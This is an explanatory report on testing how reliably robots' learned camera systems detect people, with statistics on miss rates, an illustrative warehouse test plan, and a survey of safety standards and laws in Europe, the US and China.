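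Detection also depends on a person's posture and which parts of their body are hidden. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) tested eight detectors on nearly 195,000 pedestrians in *Beyond Overall Accuracy*. The detectors tended to miss people more often if their legs were together, their arms were straight or they were side-on to the camera. Hiding the lower body hurt detection more than hiding the head or upper body. When the left ankle was hidden, the miss rate was about 9 percentage points higher for the best detector, Cascade R-CNN, and about 32 points higher for ALFNet. This is a concern for robots working around kitchen counters and pallets, which hide people's legs. The paper also cites earlier findings that detectors miss children 1.3 to 1.4 times as often as adults and perform worse on people with darker skin in low light.

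Clothing that makes people easier for drivers to see can make them harder for a machine to detect. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research group funded by insurers, drove three cars with automatic braking towards a dummy at 25 miles an hour in the dark (*High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*, 2025). The Honda and the Mazda never slowed when the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs. The Subaru stopped in time in all but one of its trials. Night tests by the American Automobile Association also gave mixed results for high-visibility clothing, from better avoidance to "complete loss of detection" (AAA, 2025). In daylight the same clothing did no harm. A warehouse where everyone wears reflective vests therefore has to test with those vests, in its own lighting.

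Developers can't safely predict how a system will perform in untested combinations of conditions by interpolating between tested ones. When the dummy wore white, the Honda didn't slow at all on an unlit road. It cut its speed by 95 per cent under dim lighting, but by only 62 per cent when the lighting was twice as bright.

But testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Three types of person, four outfits, five postures and three light levels make 180 groups, which require 53,820 trials at 299 per group. Developers can reduce this number by narrowing the operating domain, for example by keeping the robot out of unlit aisles, and by setting separate pass marks only for the differences most likely to affect detection. A robot that meets the limit in every group also meets it overall, however often each group occurs.

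### Misses and false stops

Most detectors give each possible person a confidence score and report only those above a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. In Khoshkdahan and colleagues' tests, raising it from 0 to 0.75 increased Cascade R-CNN's miss rate from 1 to 11 per cent, and ALFNet's from 7 to 61 per cent.

False alarms add up because a robot checks for people so often. At ten checks a second, a false alarm in one check out of 10,000 causes 3.6 needless stops an hour. Requiring three detections in a row would prevent many of these stops but would add 0.2 seconds to the delay. In the walking example, the robot would have to detect the person 0.52 metres further away. Uber's test car had a one-second delay for much the same reason.

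Patel and Jung show that a strict limit on false detections can remove most of the correct ones. When the limit was 1 per cent, the thresholds shown to meet it in new conditions kept at most 29 per cent of the correct detections, and the vehicle's planning software would never have received the other real cars. One of the two detectors was trained for only half the usual time, so better detectors should lose fewer. Even so, a low rate of false detections is not evidence of safety unless the developer also reports the misses.

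Responding in stages can ease the conflict. A robot that slows down on weak evidence and stops on strong evidence loses less time to each false alarm. Bricher and Müller's arm slowed near people instead of stopping. It finished its task in about 23 seconds when the best networks controlled its speed, compared with 27 seconds when a laser scanner did.

### Why field hours fall short

The same arithmetic applies when the evidence is a robot's record of working for months without hurting anyone. To show at 95 per cent confidence that dangerous failures occur less than once in a million hours, a developer needs about three million hours of operation without one. A single robot running day and night would take 342 years. A hundred robots each working 2,000 hours a year would take 15 years, and any software update in that time could change the failure rate.

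The targets are stricter for cars. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) calculates that proving its safety target directly would take more than a billion hours of driving, equivalent to recording 3.3 million cars for a year. *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) applies the zero-failure test to fatal accidents and argues that the limit should be between one-twentieth and one-thousandth of the rate for human drivers, partly because perception is only one source of risk.

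Splitting the claim makes it easier to test. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) estimates separately how often obstacles appear and how often the system misses them:

*dangerous misses per hour = encounters per hour × miss rate*

If someone steps into a robot's path once every ten hours and the robot misses 1 person in 1,000, there will be one dangerous miss every 10,000 hours. Reducing that to one every million hours would require a miss rate of 1 in 100,000, and showing that the robot meets it would take about 300,000 trials without a miss. Staging that many encounters is a lot of work, but it is much faster than collecting three million hours of ordinary operation.

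### Simulation, targeted search and a second sensor

A simulator can run 300,000 encounters without endangering anyone, but the resulting limit applies only to the simulated camera and simulated people. To extend it to the real robot, the developer has to repeat a sample of the scenes on hardware and check that the robot brakes at similar distances, especially in scenes where it barely stopped in time in simulation.

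Random simulation also wastes most of its runs on easy scenes. A targeted search uses each result to choose a harder scene next, for example by moving the person further behind a shelf until the robot fails. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (2022) searches in this way over the errors of a perception system to find those that lead to rare accidents. The share of failures in such a search is not a miss rate, because the search favours hard scenes. If the developer knows how often each kind of scene occurs in use, weighting can correct for this:

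*weight = share of scene in real use / share of scene in the test*

If dim light accounts for 2 per cent of real encounters but half of the tests, each miss in dim light counts as 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 of a miss. If the 2 per cent estimate is wrong, the result is wrong by the same factor. Searching for faults is therefore more useful for finding ones to fix than for proving that few remain.

A second sensor can help much more. If a camera and a radar each miss 1 person in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both will miss the same person only once in a million encounters. Each sensor needs only 2,995 clean trials to support its part of the claim. *On a Formal Model* relies on a weaker assumption, that misses coincide at most *c* times as often as they would by chance:

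*P(both miss) ≤ c × P(camera misses) × P(radar misses)*

The assumption that the camera and radar fail independently needs its own test. If 5 per cent of the camera's misses have a cause that also makes the radar miss, both will miss about 1 person in 20,000, which is 50 times as many as if their failures were independent. A developer can check by collecting scenes in which the camera missed a person and running the radar on them. If the radar detects the person in all of 59 such scenes, the developer can be 95 per cent confident that it misses fewer than 5 per cent of the people the camera misses. Two cameras feeding the same encoder are likely to do badly on this test, because whatever makes the encoder miss a person in one view may well do the same in the other.

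If the robot stops whenever either sensor detects someone, it also inherits the false alarms of both.

### An illustrative test plan for a warehouse robot

The following plan is an example, and its pass marks are not recommendations. A mobile robot carries boxes in one warehouse at up to 1.0 metre per second. It has a measured delay of 0.3 seconds, brakes at 2 metres per second squared and detects people with a camera. Only adults enter the building. The developer lists three hazards and calculates a detection distance for each, including a 0.4-metre margin for position errors.

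| Hazard | Robot's speed | Detect by |
|---|---|---|
| Worker walking towards the robot | 1.0 m/s | 2.23 m |
| Worker stepping out at a blind corner, visible from 1.5 m | 0.5 m/s | 1.49 m |
| Worker kneeling or lying in the aisle | 1.0 m/s | 0.95 m |

No encoder could detect the worker at the corner early enough for a robot moving at full speed to stop, so the developer lowers the speed until the robot can stop in the distance available.

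Engineers first spend several weeks looking for failures, in simulation and with props such as tall boxes that hide a worker's face. They fix what they find and then freeze the software. The counted trials cover each hazard with ordinary clothes and with reflective workwear, in normal and dim light, which makes 12 groups. Within each group, body size, skin tone, posture and aisle change from trial to trial. A soft dummy on a trolley takes the worker's place, and volunteers behind a barrier repeat some of the scenes to check that the camera system detects people and dummies at similar distances.

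The developer wants to show a miss rate below 1 per cent in every group, with 95 per cent confidence across all 12 groups together. Dividing the 5 per cent chance of error by 12 raises the requirement from 299 trials without a miss per group to 546, or 6,552 in total. At two minutes each, these trials take about 27 eight-hour days. Alternatively, the developer could commit in advance to about 760 trials per group and allow one miss per group. If any group fails, the developer has to find the cause, change the system and test all 12 groups again with new scenes, because a fix for one condition can make others worse.

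The robot must also be usable, which means it can't stop needlessly too often. To test this, it works for ten hours on varied routes past pallets, hanging coats and empty vests. It passes if it makes no more than four needless stops, a result that supports a claim of fewer than one an hour.

Even with a perfect test result, the true miss rate could be almost 1 per cent in each group. If the robot meets a worker ten times an hour, it could miss about one person every ten hours. The developer therefore uses the camera only to slow the robot early, and relies on a safety-rated laser scanner to stop it. The scanner can miss someone leaning in from above its beam, so the developer also tests the scanner on every scene in which the camera missed a person during development.

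## What do safety standards and laws require of learned perception?

Current safety standards favour using a laser scanner rather than the learned camera system to stop the robot, as in the warehouse example. They contain detailed methods for showing that a scanner rarely fails, but much less specific guidance for a neural network that has to recognise a person.

Most of these standards come from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Following them is voluntary unless a law or a contract requires it.

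### Robots in factories, in homes and on two legs

ISO 10218 is the main standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 edition, the first major revision since 2011, makes functional-safety requirements more explicit, according to Control Design's *ISO 10218 update makes functional-safety requirements more explicit* (2025). Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a protective system, such as a scanner and the circuit that stops the arm, working when needed. The new edition also incorporates ISO/TS 15066, previously a separate document on robots that work alongside people, according to The Robot Report.

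The standard for robots in homes and public places is ISO 13482, which dates from 2014. In June 2026 its replacement, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, was a final draft awaiting formal approval. The draft covers personal and commercial robots and takes account of physical contact with people. *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), an IEEE Spectrum article by the policy researcher Jae-Seong Lee, argues that the draft sets no limits and proposes no test methods for the complexities of people and robots working together. If so, the maker of a kitchen robot will have to decide for itself how reliably the robot must detect a child's hand.

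Neither ISO 10218 nor ISO 13482 fits humanoids well. According to a proposal to ISO for a new standard, the first doesn't address the risks of a robot moving around, and the second doesn't address industrial workplaces. The planned ISO 25785-1 would fill this gap for robots that balance actively, but only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. Novanta, a supplier in the working group, reports in *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable. The standard, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, was still a committee draft in June 2026. A second part will cover how to integrate such robots into a workplace.

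Perception failures are harder to handle in robots that must balance. An industrial arm can usually cut its power when something goes wrong, but a humanoid that loses power may fall on someone nearby. It therefore needs to detect people early enough to step back or lower itself under control.

### From a risk to a performance level

A developer first lists the hazards and decides which need a safety function, such as stopping the arm when a hand comes near. The developer then uses ISO 13849, a standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls, to assign each function a required performance level from a (lowest) to e (highest).

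The required level depends on whether an injury would be slight or serious, how often people are exposed to the hazard and whether they could avoid the harm. For a robot that cuts vegetables beside a cook, the injury would be serious and exposure frequent. If the cook could usually pull a hand away in time, the required level is d; otherwise it is e.

Each level limits how often the safety function may fail dangerously. IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic safety systems, uses safety integrity levels (SILs) in a similar way.

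| Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour, fewer than | Average time between failures at that limit | Corresponding SIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 hours | None |
| b | 1 in 100,000 | 100,000 hours | 1 |
| c | 3 in 1 million | 333,000 hours | 1 |
| d | 1 in 1 million | 1 million hours | 2 |
| e | 1 in 10 million | 10 million hours | 3 |

The 2011 edition of ISO 10218 normally required level d, with a design in which no single fault disables the safety function.

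A scanner's maker can estimate its failure rate from the known failure rates of its parts and the share of faults that its self-checks detect. Suppose the parts fail dangerously once in 50,000 hours on average, and the self-checks detect 99 per cent of those faults in time to stop the machine. The remaining 1 per cent cause a dangerous failure once in 5 million hours on average, which is within the limit for level d. A full assessment also covers the circuit design, faults that could disable both channels at once, and the software.

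### Why these rates fit learned errors poorly

That calculation works for random hardware failures, such as a broken wire or a worn relay. But an encoder that misses a worker in a reflective vest hasn't broken, and it will probably miss the same worker again in the same light. Its error is much closer to a systematic failure. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report known as TR 5469, uses this term for a failure with a definite cause that can be eliminated only by changing the design, manufacture or procedures.

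Duplicating the hardware doesn't help with such errors. Many machines that meet level d have two channels that check each other, so one can stop the machine if the other fails. If both channels run the same encoder on the same image, both will miss the worker, and the comparison will show no fault.

For ordinary software, the standards address systematic failures by having engineers write down each requirement, trace it to the code and test it. A trained network has training examples in place of written requirements. TR 5469, which India has adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), adds that engineers can't test a network's protective measures separately, because extra training data meant to reduce one risk can affect the measures against another. Xu and colleagues saw the same kind of side effect when fine-tuning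 robot policies for new camera views reduced performance elsewhere.

The hourly rate of dangerous misses also depends on how often the robot meets people. At ten encounters an hour, the camera in the warehouse plan could miss one worker every ten hours even after a perfect test, a rate 100,000 times the limit for level d. In an aisle where the robot meets one worker a day, the same camera would miss people far less often.

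By contrast, random hardware errors seem to be a minor problem for neural networks. TR 5469 cites studies that found deep networks are not very vulnerable to soft errors, in which a stray electrical disturbance changes a stored value. A computer with a level d rating may therefore run an encoder as its developer intended and still miss people. A buyer should check whether a camera system's rating covers detecting people or only the electronics.

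### Where an encoder fits in TR 5469

TR 5469 classifies uses of AI by their role in the machine and by how well existing methods can show that they are safe. It is a technical report, so it contains guidance rather than requirements, and it describes the classification scheme as an example. The robots in this table are illustrations.

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions | An encoder's output stops the arm when a hand comes near |
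| A2 | Part of the safety system, but makes no decisions for it | A network looks for signs of wear in the scanner |
| B1 and B2 | Used only to develop the safety system | A network helps engineers to design the stopping function |
| C | Outside the safety function, but can affect it indirectly | A camera slows the robot early, so the scanner has to stop it less often |
| D | Outside the safety function and unable to affect it | An encoder on a separate computer reads parcel labels |

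Most VLAs with a separate safety scanner probably belong at level C, because their movements determine how often the scanner has to act. If the same robot works in a kitchen without a scanner and relies on its camera to avoid people, the encoder is at level A1.

The other half of the scheme sorts the technology into three classes. Existing safety standards are enough for Class I. Class II needs additional methods to reduce the risk sufficiently, and engineers can identify them. For Class III, no known methods reduce the risk sufficiently. The software libraries that run a neural network can be Class I, but deep learning models are more likely to be Class II or III, according to the report. It contains no suitable set of requirements for Class III at any level from A1 to C.

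Whether a pretrained encoder is Class II or III depends on what its developer can show. A small network trained on documented images to detect hands at one workbench has a reasonable chance of being Class II. That classification is harder to justify for an encoder with 400 million parameters that another company trained on undisclosed images. TR 5469 also limits levels A1 to C to systems that finish learning before use, so those levels wouldn't cover a robot that keeps training its encoder on the job.

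### What evidence TR 5469 describes

The report links test data to the hazards a developer has identified. For a hand near a gripper, the developer would check that:

- the data include every safety-relevant scenario, such as a hand reaching in from above
- the test images cover the reasonable variations of each scenario, such as gloves, sleeves and dim light
- there are enough images, and they are varied enough
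- the results stay stable when the image changes in ways that a person would consider unimportant

It also recommends keeping test data independent of training data. This is difficult with an encoder trained on billions of internet images, which may include public test sets. New photographs of the robot's workplace avoid the problem.

The developer should define the operating domain as precisely as possible and use both simulation and physical tests. According to the report, engineers can check a stopping function by repeating it on site, but testing human detection requires a large database, sized for the target failure rate and the desired confidence.

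TR 5469 discusses internal representations directly. It gives two broad ways to verify a learned model: extracting knowledge from it that people can understand, or controlling and checking how developers built it. It describes the first as generally harder. If engineers could fully explain a network's behaviour, they could in theory treat it as Class I, but current probes and sparse autoencoders explain only a small part of what an encoder does.

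For now, the report allows internal inspection as supporting evidence. It suggests evaluating and documenting how interpretable a model is, which can help developers choose between models and investigate failures. But it warns that an explanation taken from a network's middle layers can't justify a safety claim by itself, because unexplained processing in other layers may invalidate the explanation. In Grant and colleagues' experiments on π0.5, for example, probes decoded the instruction almost perfectly, but the robot often did something else.

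The report puts more weight on the design around the network. A conventional controller can take over when a monitor detects a problem, or a supervisor can restrict the network to a safe set of actions. The monitor may use AI, but the developer has to show that it is sufficiently independent of the network it checks. That will be hard to show if both use the same pretrained encoder.

A successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to turn this guidance into requirements. Part 1 contains requirements for use alongside existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, the project page of the German standards body DIN. Part 2 will give guidance, according to ISO/IEC's proposal for it, *Artificial intelligence*, which also describes the series as the work of a joint group of AI and functional safety experts. Part 3 will contain worked examples, and comments on its committee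 draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, closed on 11 April 2026.

### Standards for cars and sensors

The car industry has gone further in writing standards for perception. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns hazards that arise when nothing has broken. A typical example is a camera that works as designed but can't distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. Uber's fatal crash is another example, since the car recorded no sensor fault.

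Under ISO 21448, developers look for triggering conditions, which are circumstances that turn a system's limitation into dangerous behaviour. They try to reduce the known dangerous scenarios and use road tests and simulation to search for unknown ones. A robot developer could apply the same method to triggering conditions such as glare from a steel worktop or a hand inside an oven glove.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, extends ISO 21448 and the car industry's functional safety standard, ISO 26262, to AI. It sets out a life cycle for datasets that includes a safety analysis, requirements, verification, validation and maintenance. It also covers testing, the collection of data from vehicles in use, and checks after retraining. It helps each project build its own assurance argument, and doesn't attempt detailed requirements that would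 guarantee a low enough risk, because AI methods and their uses vary so much. ISO limits it to road vehicles, excluding mopeds, and says it doesn't focus on the details of particular methods such as deep neural networks.

UL 4600 is a US standard for autonomous products, mainly road vehicles, first published in 2020. It is built around a safety case, which is a structured argument that a product is safe enough for a stated use. The developer makes claims, explains why they should hold and supplies evidence for each one. The standard has no single pass mark for perception. It calls for independent assessment and for measurements during use that can reveal when an assumption in the safety case has failed.

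IEC TS 62998 is closer to the needs of factories. It covers sensors that protect people, whether used alone or in combination. Developers have to consider how well a sensor detects its target in conditions such as changing light or dirt, as well as whether its electronics fail. For a camera, it usefully complements ISO 13849, but good sensor data doesn't guarantee that a learned policy will respond to it.

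| Document | Data | Testing | Operating domain | Internal representations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TR 5469 | Linked to each hazard, and independent of training data | Simulation and physical tests, sized to the target failure rate | Defined as precisely as possible | Optional evidence, insufficient alone |
| ISO 21448 | Must suit the intended function | Known dangerous scenarios and a search for unknown ones | Central to the choice of scenarios | No required probe |
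| ISO/PAS 8800 | A managed life cycle for datasets | Tests of the AI component and the whole system | Part of the safety requirements | No required probe |
| UL 4600 | Must support the claims in the safety case | Evidence for each claim, then measurements in use | Must match the claims | No required probe |
| IEC TS 62998 | Measurements of detection performance | Tests under relevant environmental conditions | The sensor's stated limits of use | Concerned with the sensor's output |

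A developer can still use a probe's result as evidence for any of these documents, as long as the claim it supports is no broader than the result.

### European law

The European Union's Machinery Regulation replaces a 2006 directive on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can assess many machines themselves. But if a safety function relies on machine learning with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", an independent body has to assess the system before sale.

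The wording doesn't make clear whether an encoder that stops learning before the robot leaves the factory counts as self-evolving. The term could cover only systems that continue to learn, or it could also cover systems whose behaviour came from training rather than explicit programming. A manufacturer therefore shouldn't assume that freezing an encoder removes the need for an outside assessment.

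Under the regulation, if sensor data control safety-related operations, the manufacturer's technical file must describe, where appropriate, the system's capabilities, limitations, data, development and testing. Autonomous machines with self-evolving behaviour must also be able to record data about their software's safety-related decisions, and those data must remain available for a year. But a log of decisions doesn't necessarily include the camera frames that investigators would need after an accident.

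The EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component of a machine that needs an independent assessment. The provider must manage risks, keep technical documentation and logs, and allow for human oversight. The training, validation and test data must be relevant and sufficiently representative of the intended use. The system must also be accurate and robust enough for its purpose, but the act does not set a limit on how often it may miss people or require a test of its internal features.

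These high-risk rules were originally due to apply to AI in products such as machinery from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until 2 August 2028 at the latest, as part of wider changes to the act. Manufacturers should therefore plan from the current consolidated text, not the version published in 2024.

Both laws give manufacturers a reason to keep learned perception out of the safety function. If a conventional scanner stops the robot and the encoder only helps the robot do its task, the special assessment for self-evolving safety systems may not apply. The manufacturer must still show that the scanner protects people from everything the robot might do.

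### Practice in the United States

US regulators rely less on approval before sale. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration has no standard specifically for robots, but employers must protect workers from recognised serious hazards and follow general rules on guarding machines. Industry standards help establish what a careful employer should do. The United States adopted the earlier ISO 10218 as ANSI R15.06 and in 2025 was preparing a version based on the new edition, according to *A3 Announces Revises Standard for Industrial Robot Safety*. The trade site Robot Today's *Standards and Regulations* lists the new US version as ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025.

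Robot Today describes the North American approach as certifying the application rather than the robot. This suits learned perception, since the same encoder may detect workers well in one aisle and badly in another. But it leaves much of the work to the company that installs the robot, and that company may not have access to the encoder's features or training data.

Household robots fall under general consumer product law, which requires companies to report certain dangerous defects but doesn't normally require approval before sale. As with Waymo's recalls, regulators often learn about a perception problem only after a product is in use.

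### China's six humanoid standards

In October 2026 China announced six national standards for humanoid robots, which take effect on 1 April 2027. They cover general requirements, environmental perception, decision-making and planning, motion control, task operation and simulation platforms. The perception part, GB/T 48317.2-2026, is a recommended standard, so companies don't automatically have to follow it. It is meant to bring together scattered technical requirements and make products easier to compare, according to Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026).

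Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026) gives figures from other parts of the series, but none from the perception part:

| Requirement or recommendation | Figure |
|---|---|
| Accuracy in extracting and combining information (decision-making part) | At least 95% |
| Updates on the state of the robot's own body | At least 200 a second |
| Time to calculate a whole-body movement | At most 20 milliseconds |
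| Success at grasping rigid objects with one arm | At least 90% |
| Success at grasping soft or fragile objects | At least 85% |
| Recommended top speed near people | 0.5 m/s |

The 95 per cent figure comes closest to a perception requirement, but it is far too weak for a safety limit. If it applied to detecting people, a robot could miss one person in 20 and still meet it. The 200 updates a second come from sensors that measure the robot's own joints and posture, so a robot could satisfy that rule even if its policy, like π0.7, received new camera images only two or three times a second.

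The speed recommendation improves safety more because it helps even when the encoder is slow. With a 0.3-second delay and braking at 2 metres per second squared, a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second must detect a walking adult at least 1.09 metres away, compared with 1.83 metres at 1 metre per second. A humanoid that can't brake that hard without falling would need more distance.

The simulation standard could make test results easier to compare. CCTV's *首批人形机器人领域国家标准发布* (2026) says the standard sets out a common platform and test methods so that others can reproduce the results. A separate industry standard, YD/T 6770-2026, has covered tests of robots' AI in simulation and the real world since 1 June 2026. *加速产业规模化 具身智能标准持续完善* (郭, 2026) says this second standard specifies how to set up the environment, build a library of tasks and calculate scores.

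China is still working on safety standards for humanoids. In July 2026, a standards committee under the industry ministry presented research on a framework that would cover robots from development to retirement (杨, 2026). The ministry has also proposed developing at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, including some on testing and safety, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

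### Should a learned encoder be part of a safety function?

Many safety engineers would keep the encoder out of the safety function and use conventional sensors, such as scanners, to stop the machine. A scanner's task is simple, its failures are well understood, and its approval doesn't lapse whenever someone fine-tunes the policy. The robot's developer can also improve the encoder often without repeating the whole safety assessment.

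Others argue that refusing to use AI can leave people less safe. A learned system might detect some of what scanners miss, and it may prevent injuries even if it occasionally makes errors.

Michael Kindermann, head of functional safety at the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, sees merit in both positions. In *ISO and IEC Technical Specifications on Functional Safety and AI* (Kindermann, 2025), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, he writes that an engineer who used AI in a safety function today would have to justify the risk, but that engineers might someday have to justify not using AI that could have prevented an accident. Some of his colleagues think that day will never come, while others think it has already come for applications simpler than self-driving cars.

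Which side is right depends largely on whether a conventional sensor can detect the hazard. In a fenced cell or a warehouse aisle, it usually can, so keeping the encoder outside the safety function is the better choice there.

A robot that hands tools to people or works in a home may have no conventional sensor that covers the hazard. The developer should first reduce the harm a missed detection can cause, by limiting speed and force and keeping sharp tools out of the gripper. If the remaining risk still depends on recognising a hand, the encoder is part of a safety function, even if the manual describes it as a convenience feature. The developer then needs a safety case for the encoder or has to leave the task out.

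A safety case for handing over a screwdriver might include these claims:

| Claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| A missed hand won't lead to a serious injury | Measured gripping force and speed in the worst case | A sharper tool or a stronger gripper |
| The robot detects hands in all declared conditions | Counted trials, with separate results for gloves, skin tones and lighting | Too many misses in any one group |
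| The robot responds to the hand and not to a cue that usually accompanies it | Matched scenes with and without a hand, supported by probes and feature swaps | The robot stops for an empty sleeve but not for a bare hand |
| The evidence applies to the robot on sale | Version records and repeated tests after each change | New encoder weights, or a camera in another position |

Probes can also save effort by revealing a weakness, such as trouble with gloved hands, before the developer runs hundreds of trials, but they can't replace the trials.

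Some engineers would apply lighter rules where AI reduces risk only slightly, below SIL 1. Kindermann notes this view but argues that even there, AI developers should manage requirements, track versions and give solid proof that their concept works. That is a reasonable minimum for a camera that only slows a robot near people, since workers may come to rely on it and stand closer than they would without it.
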